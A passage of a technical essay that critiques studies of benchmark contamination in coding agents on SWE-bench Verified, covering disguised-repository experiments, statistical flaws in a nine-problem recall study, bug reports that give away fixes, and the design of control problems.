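Another approach is to change how the repository looks without changing what it does, and see whether the agent still finds its way. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* does this with a system called SchrodingerRepo, which makes four changes:

1. It rewords the bug report. One model rewrites the text, another checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
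2. It renames the project's files, modules, classes and functions. `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` then becomes `Ledger` in other names too. The agent sees only the new names, while a translator converts its commands so that they run on the original code.
3. It reorders the functions and classes within a file, where their order makes no difference.
4. It rewrites the code near the bug so that it does the same thing in a different form.

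The third and fourth changes affect only the files in the gold patch. SchrodingerRepo keeps a changed version only if the bug is still there and the tests that should pass still pass.

The experiment ran four models on Verified in mini-swe-agent, a simple agent program, at temperature 0 and a limit of 250 actions. The results are averages over three differently disguised versions of each problem. Gemini attempted only the 300 problems with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its fall is not directly comparable with the other models'.

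| Model | Pass rate, original | Pass rate, disguised | Actions, original | Actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 (+62%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 (+76%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 (+116%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 (+81%) |

Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Exploration accounted for 81.6% of the extra actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek, the two models with a published breakdown. Exploration includes moving around the repository, searching, reading and running small pieces of code to see what they do. An evaluator would need to compare these shares with the agents' normal behaviour, because an agent that already spent 80% of its actions exploring would spend the same share of its extra actions exploring if its whole run simply became longer.

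The researchers also tested each change separately on three of the models. The table shows by how many percentage points each change lowered the pass rate.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded report | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| New names | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| New order | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Rewritten code | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All four | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

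Renaming had by far the largest effect, and for DeepSeek it had as much effect as all four changes together. Rewriting the code near the bug made little difference, although it should hinder a model that is reciting a patch, because the remembered lines no longer match the file. A model could adapt a remembered fix to the new code, so this doesn't rule out recall. But the pattern is better explained by the agent losing its familiarity with the project than by it losing a memorised patch.

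### One bug in two versions of Django

The paper's worked example is django-11999. When a field has a fixed set of choices, Django creates a method that returns the readable label for the current choice. For a field called `foo`, the method is `get_foo_display()`. The bug was that Django overwrote the programmer's own version of this method.

In the original repository, the agent listed the files and searched for the method's name under `django/db/models/`, which returned two files. In the first, the agent saw that Django installed its own method without checking whether one already existed. It looked briefly at the second and then added the check. The run took 37 actions.

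In the disguised repository, the folder was called `storage_engine/object_models/` and the method's name followed the pattern `render_..._label`. The agent listed the Python files, looked through the top-level folders and searched both code and tests before it found the right place. It then read the surrounding code, the tests and the configuration, and set up a small example of the bug. The agent submitted the same patch, but took 217 actions, almost six times as many as before.

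The original run contains only modest evidence of prior knowledge, because the bug report supplied the search term and anyone who has used Django could guess the folder. The matching patches don't show whether the agent remembered the fix. It may have worked out the repair from the disguised code, in which case it didn't need to recall it in the original. Or it may have recognised Django despite the new names and remembered the fix. Checking for an existing method before overwriting it is such a natural repair that two programmers working separately would probably both choose it.

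The second run also came within 33 actions of the limit. Some agents may have failed in the disguised repositories only because they ran out of actions.

### Whether the fall in pass rates measures memory

New names may make the work harder even for an agent that has never seen the project. A good name tells the reader what the code does, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting when the code handles database queries. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of programs, which doesn't depend on the names. After renaming, first-attempt accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. Le and colleagues think names prompt models to retrieve memorised patterns. Even if so, renaming can lower scores on tasks where the model has no patch to recall.

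Li and colleagues made different changes to the Verified repositories. They routed imports through four extra files, placed similar-looking decoys near the faulty file, and moved fixed values into separate data files. The average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents looked at nearly three times as many files. Li and colleagues conclude that agents are poor at reasoning across files, and do not attribute the fall to lost memory. Their results resemble SchrodingerRepo's, so lower scores and longer searches could come from either lost memory or poor reasoning across files.

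*Schrödinger's Code Repository* uses 110 SWE-rebench problems that date from after GPT-5.4-mini's release as a control, to check whether the disguise makes problems harder in themselves. With all four changes applied, GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate stayed at 17.27%, and its average number of actions rose by 8%, from 15.82 to 17.11. The paper concludes that the disguise does not make the problems inherently harder.

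The unchanged pass rate is weak support for that, because 17.27% is only 19 of the 110 problems. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about 24% fewer problems with the disguise. The same proportional drop here would be four or five problems, which random variation between runs could easily hide. If results changed between identical runs as often as they did in *WatchPoint*, about 13 of the 110 would change, and a net difference of three or four in either direction would be normal. Averaging over several runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

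The number of actions is more informative than the pass rate because it can still rise when the pass rate is low. It rose by 8% on the new problems and 76% on Verified. If the new names were very confusing in themselves, the agent should have needed many more actions on both. However, the control was run only on GPT-5.4-mini, not on DeepSeek, whose actions more than doubled on Verified.

The new problems also come from different projects. The paper notes that actions increased more in well-known, long-established repositories. An agent has little familiarity to lose in an obscure project, so the control can't separate knowing a project from recalling its fixes. New bugs from SWE-bench's own 12 projects that date from after the model's training would be a better comparison, because the agent would know the project but could not have seen the fix.

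In another of the paper's experiments, the models answered 144 questions about how three other repositories work, so they had no fix to recall. The disguise still increased DeepSeek's number of actions by 43% and GPT-5.4-mini's by 18%, while their scores fell by 0.55 and 4.64 points from starting scores above 70. So at least some of the extra exploration on Verified probably has nothing to do with memorised patches.

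An agent can also locate a bug without being able to fix it. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 problems that none of their 19 agents solved, although each gold patch changes no more than eight lines. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten. One of these problems, matplotlib-23476, concerns a figure whose resolution doubled each time someone saved and reloaded it on a high-resolution Mac screen. The developers added three lines to the code that saves figures. The agent found that file but tried to fix the bug by changing four others, which handle the display, so it did not use the public fix even if it had memorised it.

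### Questioning the model before it sees the repository

The recall test in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* comes closer to measuring knowledge of the fix. Human experts divided each problem description into pieces, from general to specific. The model first received the task's identifier and a few general pieces, with no access to the code, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts compared its answer with the hidden solution and looked for correct details that were not in the prompt. They then either revealed another piece or pressed the model for specifics.

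In this test, every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the Verified problems, which is similar to the 60% to 76% of problems for which Liang and colleagues' models could name a correct file. Naming a file or symbol is enough for the lowest grade of recall, so much of the 65% may come from familiarity with the projects. The rate of recall for the patch or tests is more relevant to memorised solutions. It was more than 18%, within the range that Liang and colleagues found when models had to continue the code word for word.

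Both figures rely on difficult judgements. The experts knew the solution and decided when to continue, which gave the model several chances to say something that matched. Each new piece of the description also made the repair easier to work out. A programmer could propose an early `return` from the title of the django-11451 report alone, and an expert might count it as recall of the repair. Two experts could also disagree about where a description of the repair ends and the patch's content begins.

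The task identifier contains the project's name and the pull request number, so it may help a model recall something it would not have remembered during an ordinary attempt.

Researchers could test how much these difficulties matter by including control problems that the model could not have seen, without telling the experts which ones they were. If the experts reported patch-level recall on 5% of the controls, for example, about 13 of the 18 percentage points would remain as evidence of recall.

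## What the nine-problem experiment does and does not show

Song's experiment is the main published test of these signals on repository repair. The signals distinguished recalled patches from worked-out ones without error. That result looks much weaker considering how Song decided which patches Claude Opus 4.6 had recalled, and why the model solved some problems and not others.

### How Song chose and tested the problems

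Song took three groups of three problems from SWE-bench Verified and ran five trials on each problem. The last two columns count patches out of five.

| Group | Problem | Reason for choosing it | Applied | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: suspected recall | django-11451 | GPT-5.2's answer in OpenAI's audit | 5 | 5 |
| | django-11099 | Gemini 3 Flash's answer in the audit | 5 | 5 |
| | astropy-13236 | Claude Opus 4.5's answer in the audit | 5 | 0 |
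| B: faulty tests | astropy-7606 | The gold patch itself fails the tests | 0 | 0 |
| | matplotlib-20488 | Certificate and build problems cause erratic failures | 0 | 0 |
| | django-10097 | The tests require something the bug report doesn't specify | 1 | 0 |
| C: controls | sklearn-14894 | No known recall or test fault, and a low solve rate | 2 | 0 |
| | pytest-7571 | Same | 0 | 0 |
| | xarray-3151 | Same | 0 | 0 |

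The signals come from issue-only trials, but Song applied and tested patches in separate runs, so the patch that passed or failed may not be the one that was scored.

The labels in group A are based on suspicious answers from other models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5), and nobody had shown that Opus 4.6 remembered any of the three fixes. Song also describes the GPT-5.2 answer as an exact copy of the gold patch "including comments", but the gold patch that OpenAI published for that problem contains no comments.

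The three problems in Group C are not the controls this experiment needs, because Opus 4.6 could have seen their fixes. Song chose them because there was no evidence that models had memorised them, but the fixes had been public for years. Wu and colleagues found 78.9% of the gold patches they checked in The Stack v2. If that rate applied independently to each control, the chance that all three fixes were missing from that collection would be about 1%.

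### The reported findings

Song reports that contamination scores perfectly separated the recalled problems from the worked-out ones, with a p-value of about 0.012. Recall appeared to be all or nothing, because scores were either very high or fairly low, with one exception. The solution to astropy-13236 looked worked out, so Song concludes that one of the three earlier labels, or 33%, was a false positive. With only three labels, that percentage means very little, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

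Song acknowledges that nine problems and one model are a small sample, mentions that a 30-problem extension is in progress, and states that all the code and data are public. As of early December 2026, neither results from the extension nor a replication by anyone else seems to have appeared.

### Why the separation had to be perfect

The p-value comes from a Mann-Whitney test of whether one group tends to score higher than another. The test compares each of the three problems in the smaller group with each of the six in the larger one, which makes 18 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the problem from the smaller group scored lower, so a U of 0 means that every problem in the smaller group scored higher than every problem in the larger one.

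Song split the nine problems by score, putting the three that scored at least 0.6 in one group and the six that scored less in the other. The test then compared the groups on that same score, so U had to be 0.

The p-value follows from the group sizes alone. There are 84 ways to choose three problems from nine, and only one of them picks the top three, so

p = 1/84 ≈ 0.012

Any nine scores with three above the cut-off would have given the same result, including nine random numbers.

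A fairer test uses the labels that Song assigned before running the model. Group A's problems rank first, second and fifth by contamination score. The fifth, astropy-13236, scored below astropy-7606 and pytest-7571, which makes two pairs in the wrong order. Four of the 84 possible choices give a U of 2 or less, so p is 4/84, or about 0.048. The same calculation for each signal separately gives:

| Signal | U | One-tailed p |
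|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 1 | 0.024 |
| Contamination score | 2 | 0.048 |
| Output tokens | 2 | 0.048 |
| Response time | 2 | 0.048 |
| Gold similarity | 3 | 0.083 |

These values count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double them, raising 0.048 to 0.095. They are also not five separate pieces of evidence, because the same two Django problems produce nearly all of the effect in every row.

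Comparing the suspected problems with only the three controls gives a U of 1 and a one-tailed p of 2/20, or 0.10. With three problems in each group, even perfect separation could not have given a p below 0.05, so the experiment was too small to test its central comparison.

### Recalled problems or easy ones

Opus 4.6 solved django-11451 and django-11099 in all ten runs on those two problems, and solved none of the other seven in 35 runs. If we group the problems by whether the model solved them, instead of by recall, then the contamination score, diversity, gold similarity, output length and response time each separate the two groups perfectly. There are 36 ways to choose two problems from nine, so p is 1/36, or about 0.028, for each signal. This grouping isn't circular, because the tests that decide whether a patch passes don't use any of these signals.

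The data therefore fit the idea that the signals detect easy problems at least as well as they fit the idea that they detect recalled ones. Sorting the nine problems both ways shows what is missing:

| | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 0.6 or more) | 2 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 6 |

The experiment does not show what Opus 4.6's output looks like when the model works out a correct repair rather than recalling it. Such a repair might also be short, quick and the same every time. Brand and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, describe SWE-bench Verified as mainly simple bug fixes in familiar repositories, so a strong model can probably solve many of its problems by working them out.

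The way Song chose the problems made this gap likely. The controls had to have solve rates below 50% on public leaderboards. Group B consisted of problems whose tests are liable to reject good answers. That accounts for six of the seven unsolved problems.

The failures are also weaker evidence about the model's reasoning than they seem. Of the 35 failed patches, 27 did not apply to the repository, so the tests ran on only eight. The other 27 may include correct fixes.

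Song also argues that two problems in group B, matplotlib-20488 and django-10097, have faulty tests because the model produced varied and plausible solutions that all failed. But only one of those ten patches applied. The other nine never reached the tests, so their failure is not evidence that the tests are faulty. The tests may well be faulty, as Song had reason to think beforehand.

Some of the other failures may have come from the test environment. Song used a Python 3.11 container, but many SWE-bench problems date from earlier versions of Python. OpenAI lists the Python version as one factor that can make a benchmark test fail even when the solution is correct. Running each gold patch in the same container would show which problems could be passed there.

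### What the bug reports give away

Besides memorisation and the ease of the problems, the bug reports in the model's prompt could explain the Django results, because both reports contain a repair.

| Problem | What the bug report supplies | What the developers did | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | The start of the faulty method and the exact two lines to add | Added those two lines | 0.000 |
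| django-11099 | The faulty pattern, a corrected one and the module to change | Used a slightly different corrected pattern | 0.000 |
| astropy-13236 | The code in question, with a plan to warn users first and remove it later | Removed the code at once | 0.451 |

For django-11451, Augustin quoted the method and inserted a comment at the point where the username or password might be missing. Below the method, Augustin suggested a "shortcut with" two lines. Replacing the comment with those lines produces the gold patch. Augustin also took on the ticket and wrote the pull request that became the benchmark task, which explains the match.

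When OpenAI questioned GPT-5.2 with only part of the report's title, it put the same two lines in the wrong place. Opus 4.6 had the full report, which shows where the lines belong, and its patches were correct every time. One answer from a different model is weak evidence, but the difference is what one would expect if Opus 4.6 placed the lines correctly because of the report.

The report leaves out the file's path and line numbers. Song gives these patches a gold similarity of 1.000, and if the comparison included the patch headers, Opus 4.6 also produced the right line number. That would show that it had memorised the old version of the file, but not that it had memorised the change.

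For django-11099, Grosse named the two validators to change, supplied a new pattern and called the change "trivial". Grosse's ticket is marked "yes" for "easy pickings" in Django's issue tracker.

Whether Opus 4.6 wrote Grosse's `\A` or the developers' `^` could help identify its source. The two behave identically in this code, so either should pass. If it wrote `\A`, it was following the report. If it wrote `^`, it may have remembered the developers' version, or it may have changed only the end of the pattern because that was where the bug was.

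We can't tell from the published gold similarity of 0.911 whether the model wrote `\A` or exactly the developers' code. If BLEU is calculated over the whole patch, split at spaces, using runs of up to four words, a patch identical to the developers' except for `\A` in both new lines would score about 0.93. One with exactly the developers' code but without the opening header line would score about 0.95. Song's program may split the text differently, so we can't confidently match either figure to 0.911. Reading one of the five saved patches would show which the model wrote.

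The django-11099 results still give some evidence of prior knowledge. The gold patch contains several unchanged lines from the file, including the wording of an error message, and Grosse's report quotes none of them. A similarity as high as 0.911 suggests that Opus 4.6 reproduced most of that text without seeing the repository, and all five patches applied. The model very probably knew the file. That does not establish that it knew the fix, though it could have learned that too from Django's later code. Django's current public source code has the corrected pattern. The repaired login method is also public, and *Security concerrn in ModelBackend*, a 2025 bug report by heindrickdumdum0217 about another matter, quotes it.

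So Opus 4.6 could have got each repeated patch from the report in front of it, from a later copy of Django or from the original pull request. It could also have worked out the repair itself. Any of these would produce low diversity and high gold similarity. A useful next experiment would be to delete the suggested repairs from the two reports and run the trials again. If the patches then varied, that would suggest they had come from the reports.

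The astropy-13236 report, as copied on Lightrun, proposes adding a warning for users now and removing the code in a later version. A model could reasonably add the warning, remove the code or try to combine the two, and could word the warning in many ways. Someone inspecting Song's five patches found five different approaches. Across the three suspected problems, the patches were identical where the report recommended one small edit and varied where it described a change in two stages. Three problems are too few to establish a pattern, but explaining this one requires no assumption about what Opus 4.6 had memorised.

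### How often the prompt contains the answer

Bug reports that contain their own fix are common enough to affect any study of this kind. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 SWE-bench problems that GPT-4 had solved using the agent program SWE-agent. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the gold patch and read the bug report and its comments. They found the solution in the report or comments for 82 of the 251 problems (32.67%), and for 37 of the 112 solved problems in SWE-bench Verified (33.04%).

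Aleithan and colleagues write that models receive the comments as well as the issue report. SWE-bench stores early comments in a separate field called `hints_text`, but its developers have said that leaderboard entries may not use that field. If GPT-4 never saw the comments, a solution that appeared only there couldn't have helped it, and the figure of 32.67% is too high.

The problem remains because some of the solutions are in the reports. In Aleithan and colleagues' example from the mathematics library SymPy, the report contains the code needed for the repair. Even if only half of the 37 leaked solutions in Verified were in the reports, that would be about one in six of the solved problems.

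Aleithan's 2025 master's thesis revises the figures to 33.47% for SWE-bench and 38.39% for Verified. The revised figures include reports and comments that only hint at the solution, so they depend more on the reader's judgement. Some of the original judgements about patches were also mistaken. The 2024 paper calls one Django patch incorrect because it reverses a dictionary's keys, while the developers' version reverses the dictionary itself. In Python, both give the same result. That error was about whether a patch was correct, not whether its solution had leaked, but the same three people judged both.

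GPT-4 solved only 22.4% of the Verified problems, and it may have done best on those whose bug reports contained the fix. Current models solve many more, so such problems probably make up a smaller share of their successes. An evaluator can still expect dozens of them in a full run, and a model that follows a fix given in the report will often look as if it is reciting a memorised solution. It is therefore worth reading the bug report for every flagged problem before drawing conclusions about memory.

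### A memorised answer that nobody has found

The remaining flagged problem is astropy-7606, where Song thinks Opus 4.6 had memorised a solution other than the gold patch. Song calls the problem a mixture of contamination and faulty tests.

This conclusion is partly built into the method. Alongside the contamination score, Song calculates a score for faulty tests. One of its rules applies when a problem's diversity is below 0.05 and its gold similarity is below 0.5, and treats the model as having memorised a solution that differs from the gold patch. A problem would also meet both conditions if the model worked out the same wrong repair five times.

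None of the five astropy-7606 patches applied. For the two Django problems, Song takes successful application as a sign of recall, arguing that memorised patches are precise enough to fit code the model hasn't seen. By the same reasoning, the failure of all five patches here should count against recall. A patch from a real discussion or an abandoned pull request would normally have fitted some version of the file. It may have been written for a different version than the benchmark's, but then it should be possible to find that version or the discussion, and Song doesn't identify either.

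The way Song analysed the data seemed to give the case some support. Separate Claude sessions examined the three groups, a sensible precaution against one session's conclusions influencing another's. The session for group B classified astropy-7606 as a simple case of faulty tests. The session for group C then checked the other groups' raw data and noticed the signs of contamination. However, both sessions were reading the same few numbers, and the second added an interpretation rather than a new observation.

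A simpler explanation is that Opus 4.6 was strongly biased towards one repair and made the same wrong guess about the surrounding code each time. This would not mean the bug was easy, since a model can be consistently wrong. Supporting the claim of memorisation would require finding the repeated patch, or a distinctive part of it, in text that existed before Opus 4.6's training ended.

### Whether recall is all or nothing

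How one interprets astropy-7606 also affects the claim that models recall a fix either completely or not at all. Its score of 0.641 is the only one between 0.529 and 0.956. Song treats it as a special mixture rather than as partial recall, which leaves two cases of complete recall and none of partial recall.

Two cases can't support a general rule. If half of all recalled solutions were only partial, two randomly chosen cases would both be complete a quarter of the time. Song also didn't choose these two at random, but looked for problems where another model had reproduced the fix nearly word for word. Song rejected nine other problems, including django-10914 and django-10924, for "ambiguous contamination signals". If partial recall exists, we might expect to find it in problems like those.

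The formula also widens the gap, because it gives so much weight to exact repetition. A model that remembers half a fix and works out the rest can score in the same range as models that solve the whole problem themselves. GPT-5.2's recall of the name `edit_only` is probably an example of this partial knowledge. Song acknowledges that intermediate cases may appear in a larger sample.

### One problem, two versions of Claude

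Song's remaining claim is that contamination depends on the model and the date as well as the problem, so a problem can be contaminated for one version but not the next. Song infers this from astropy-13236, which OpenAI had presented as an example of strong contamination in Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 scored below the cut-off on it.

That does not follow from this comparison, because the two versions were given different tests. Opus 4.5 answered GPT-5's direct questions about the project's code, whereas Opus 4.6 received a bug report and had to write a fix. A model could do well at the first task and still show no recall in the second. The claim is still reasonable in general, since companies train successive models on different data.

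The evidence for the original label was also weak, since Opus 4.5 reproduced only the old code from memory, and Opus 4.6 might be able to do the same. Song's result is reasonable evidence that Opus 4.6 did not reproduce the gold patch in these trials, but not that it learned less than Opus 4.5 about the project or even the fix. Opus 4.6 may have learned in training that the developers removed the code, yet still followed the report's advice to warn users first.

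An evaluator would need to give both models both tests to find a difference between the versions. The questioning would be hard to repeat exactly on Opus 4.6, because OpenAI supplied the opening words of Opus 4.5's reply and Anthropic no longer allows that for the newer model. Running five issue-only trials on Opus 4.5 would be easier. If Opus 4.5's patches varied as much as those of Opus 4.6, the apparent change between versions would probably be due to the change of test.

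## Separating recall from easy and forced fixes

A fix is forced when the bug or its report constrains it so tightly that competent programmers write nearly the same patch. A model that works out a forced fix can look the same as one that recalls it, and Song's experiment could not separate the two. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how the same model behaves on similar bugs it has never seen, and how other models behave on the same bug.

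### How often separate solvers write the same fix

The best figures come from *DDBench*, which contains 60 bugs from 13 distributed systems, programs that run as several cooperating processes. Its researchers sorted the 204 passing patches by how they relate to the developers' fixes:

| Relation to the developers' fix | Patches |
|---|---|
| No line in common | 44 |
| A line in common, but no shared structure | 12 |
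| Partial overlap | 90 |
| Part of the developers' fix and nothing else | 10 |
| The same logic in different code | 38 |
| The whole of the developers' fix, plus other changes | 5 |
| The software could not fully parse the patch | 5 |

The researchers counted 53 patches as strongly similar to the developers' fix: 10 partial copies, 38 equivalents and 5 that contained the whole fix. They then read the trajectory behind each one. Of the 53 patches, 47 came from just six bugs that allowed few natural repairs, and the other six patches made broader repairs than the developers had. Based on similarity alone, the researchers would have suspected recall in all 53 patches, even though the model had little choice in most of them.

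The models may still have recalled those 47 patches rather than worked them out, since the developers' fixes were public and a model can recall a forced fix as easily as any other. The researchers had also already seen the matches when they judged how much choice each bug allowed. The evidence would be more convincing if programmers who hadn't seen any of the patches labelled each bug as forced or open, or wrote their own fixes for comparison. The 204 patches also seem to be a selection, since the pass rates in the paper imply about 251 successful runs on the 31 hardest bugs alone.

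*DDBench* also checked whether models did better on older bugs or in more popular projects, as they might if they were recalling fixes. The correlations with pass rate were close to zero (−0.109 for the date of the fix and 0.014 for popularity). But with only 60 bugs, the true correlation with date could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.15, so the check could have missed a moderate advantage on older bugs.

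### What a similarity check can establish

*SWE Atlas* also checked for copying in its refactoring tasks. It used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines two patches share divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. Passing patches averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. The researchers concluded that the agents had written their solutions independently, because copying would have produced a cluster of scores near 1.

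An average can't show whether there was such a cluster. If 40% of the patches were exact copies and the rest averaged 0.18, the mean would still be 0.51. Jaccard similarity can also look low for patches that have a lot in common. Two patches that each add 100 lines and share 67 score only 67/133, or 0.50. Some overlap is also unavoidable, because 64% of the tasks specify the new code's interface. The averages rule out verbatim copying on most tasks, but they can't show whether an agent recalled any particular solution. The researchers acknowledge that their check doesn't prove there was no memorisation.

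Shen and colleagues tested the same models on 300 security bugs with and without access to the repository. The table shows the share of patches above the study's similarity cut-off of 0.75.

| Model | Given only the relevant code | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

They suggest that the extra context helps a model recall more. But the agents, unlike the models on their own, could also compile the code and test their patches, so they probably wrote more correct ones. A correct patch is more likely to resemble the developers' fix, whether or not the model remembers that fix.

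Shen and colleagues then built new tasks by moving old bugs into later versions of the projects and altering the code around them. The share above the cut-off fell to between 0% and 1.4%. We would expect this drop if the changes had removed the benefit of memory, but the new tasks also differed in other ways. Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose fixes lay outside the functions named in the crash report, and about 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed a different part of the code from the reference patch. To isolate the effect of memory, they would need to run the same bugs with and without the alterations and compare only the patches that worked.

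### Choosing control problems

All three of these checks compare patches with a known fix, but none measures how often the same model would match a fix it could not have seen. Control problems supply that figure. The procedure is:

1. Find bugs that developers fixed after the model's training ended, in the same project if possible. If the company doesn't publish a training cutoff, use bugs fixed after the model's release.
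2. Match each suspect problem with several controls that have a similar patch size, number of changed files and difficulty. Match them also on how much of the fix the bug report gives away.
3. Run the suspect problems and the controls together, under the same conditions.
4. Compare solved problems with solved problems. The solved controls show what the model's output looks like when it works out a correct repair.
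5. Run models from other families on the same problems.
6. Choose the cut-off for each signal using some of the controls, then measure how many of the remaining controls it wrongly flags.
7. Apply the cut-off to the suspect problems.

A good control for django-11451 would be a recent Django bug with a two-line fix that the reporter had suggested. If the model writes the developers' patch in all five trials on several such controls, five identical patches on django-11451 are not evidence of recall.

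The measure of difficulty must come from a source other than the model under test. If the model solves a hard problem every time because it remembers the fix, its solve rate would make the problem look easy. The evaluator would then match the problem with easy controls, on which the model also writes short and repetitive answers, and would miss the recall. SWE-bench Verified has human estimates of how long each fix should take. In Wu and colleagues' breakdown, 194 problems should take less than 15 minutes, 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 between one and four hours, and three more than four hours. An evaluator could ask programmers to make the same estimates for the controls.

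Controls drawn from other projects can mislead. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) describes a system that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs. The system did notably worse on recent problems from SWE-rebench than on older benchmarks. The paper gives contamination as a possible reason, but also notes that the new problems came from 152 projects, most of them less popular than those in SWE-bench. The newer-problem control in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* has the same weakness.

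The fix for a recent bug may also already exist in older code. When Wu and colleagues tested their detector on repositories created after the training data ended, it wrongly flagged some as seen. In 90.3% of these errors, the new repository contained code reused from older ones. The evaluator should therefore search older public code for distinctive lines from a control's gold patch before accepting that control.

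Unpublished fixes avoid this problem. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a test of repairs to robot software, has 33 bugs. Fourteen have unpublished fixes, and another eight have fixes that came after the models' training. It also leaves the bug report out of the prompt, so the report can't reveal the fix. But robot software is a poor match for Django or Astropy, and writing unpublished fixes for those projects would take expert time.

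Older problems that the model solves without having seen the fix would also help. Wu and colleagues found 61 problems in SWE-bench Verified that all of the top ten submissions solved, although the repaired code was no longer in the repository when the models' training ended. Of these, 49 needed changes to only one file, and 35 had reports describing a specific case that triggers the bug. These problems are useful controls because they come from the same projects and period as the problems suspected of being memorised. They are less certain controls than recent bugs, because a model could have learned the fix from an earlier copy of the code or from the original pull request.

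### Comparing model families

The best example of calibrating a memory test comes from mathematics. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examined partial-prompt tests, which give a model the first part of a benchmark problem and check whether it can complete the text. The study tested seven open models on the 500 MATH-500 problems, with 60 recent AIME competition problems as controls. Half of the controls were from 2026 and newer than every model.

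Anand gave each model the first 60% of a problem and flagged the problem if the model's continuation had a ROUGE-L similarity of at least 0.75 to the real text. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Problems with less text left to complete were flagged much more often. For Qwen2.5-7B, 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words remaining were flagged, compared with only 5.5% of those with at least 25. Across the seven models, problems with eight or fewer words remaining produced between 49% and 73% of all flags but made up only 36% of the problems.

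A short ending is often easy to predict. Many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains when the model is given 80% of the text. With that much text, even a test that required an exact match flagged 8.6% of the controls, but it flagged none when the model was given 60%.

Anand then compared each model with models from other families. He counted a flag as specific to one model only if that model's similarity was at least 0.75 and the median for the other families was below 0.5. If the other models could also complete the text, it was probably predictable.

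| Model | Flagged at first | Flagged after comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| The other five models | 5.8% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The comparison removed most of the flags for every model except Qwen2.5-7B, which kept about half. The Qwen2.5 models still stood out when Anand gave them 40% or 80% of the text instead. A different correction, which compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length, removed only 21% of the flags. Most of the false alarms therefore came from problems whose own text was predictable, rather than from stock phrases that many problems share.

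The same reasoning applies to patches, although nobody has tested these thresholds on them. For a patch, the remaining text corresponds to whatever the model has to add beyond the bug report and the faulty code. For django-11451 that is very little, because the bug report contains the fix. An evaluator should report flags separately for short and long patches, after removing anything the prompt gives away.

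The comparison between families needs only the gold similarity of each model's patches. In this invented example, one model scores 0.95 on two problems:

| Problem | Suspect model | Models from three other families | Median of the others | Specific to the suspect model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.91, 0.88, 0.40 | 0.88 | No |
| B | 0.95 | 0.42, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.35 | Yes |

If most other models also write something close to the gold patch, the fix may be forced. If only the suspect model does, it may have recalled the patch, but it may also be the only model able to solve the problem. The comparison should therefore include only models whose patches pass the tests. If no other model passes, the comparison can't show whether the suspect model recalled the patch.

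The greater difficulty is that several model families may have memorised the same fix. Wu and colleagues found evidence that every closed model they analysed had been trained on the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified. If all the models learned a patch from the same public code, they will all reproduce it, and the comparison will remove a correct memorisation flag. This could easily happen with django-11099, where both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 came very close to the gold patch.

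A flag that remains after the comparison is therefore stronger evidence of recall, but a model may still have recalled the fix even if its flag disappears. Recent bugs are useful controls because no model family can have memorised their fixes. If several families write the same patches as the developers on recent two-line bugs, forced fixes must be common among bugs of that kind. If their patches match the developers' much more often on old bugs than on well-matched new ones, the more likely explanation is that the families memorised the same fixes.

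### How many flags are right

A detector that catches most memorised problems can still be wrong about half the problems it flags. Suppose a model has memorised the fixes for 18% of a 500-problem benchmark, which is close to the minimum rate of patch or test recall that *Schrödinger's Code Repository* found on SWE-bench Verified. If the detector catches 90% of the memorised problems and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, it will flag 81 memorised problems and 82 others.

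- The model has memorised 90 fixes, and the detector flags 81 of them.
- The model has not memorised the other 410, and the detector flags 82 of them.

The detector flags 163 problems, of which 81 are correct, or 49.7%. In general, if b is the share of problems memorised, s the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

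The table gives the result for other values, with s kept at 90%.

| False-positive rate | 5% memorised | 18% memorised | 40% memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 50% | 75% |
| 5% | 49% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 83% | 95% | 98% |

Reducing false positives makes a large difference when few of the fixes are memorised, so the evaluator should measure the false-positive rate before choosing a cut-off. With 100 solved controls, for example, the evaluator could set the cut-off to flag no more than five, then check it on a fresh set, because a cut-off usually looks better on the problems used to choose it. Shen and colleagues set their cut-off on 100 tasks and tested it on another 100.

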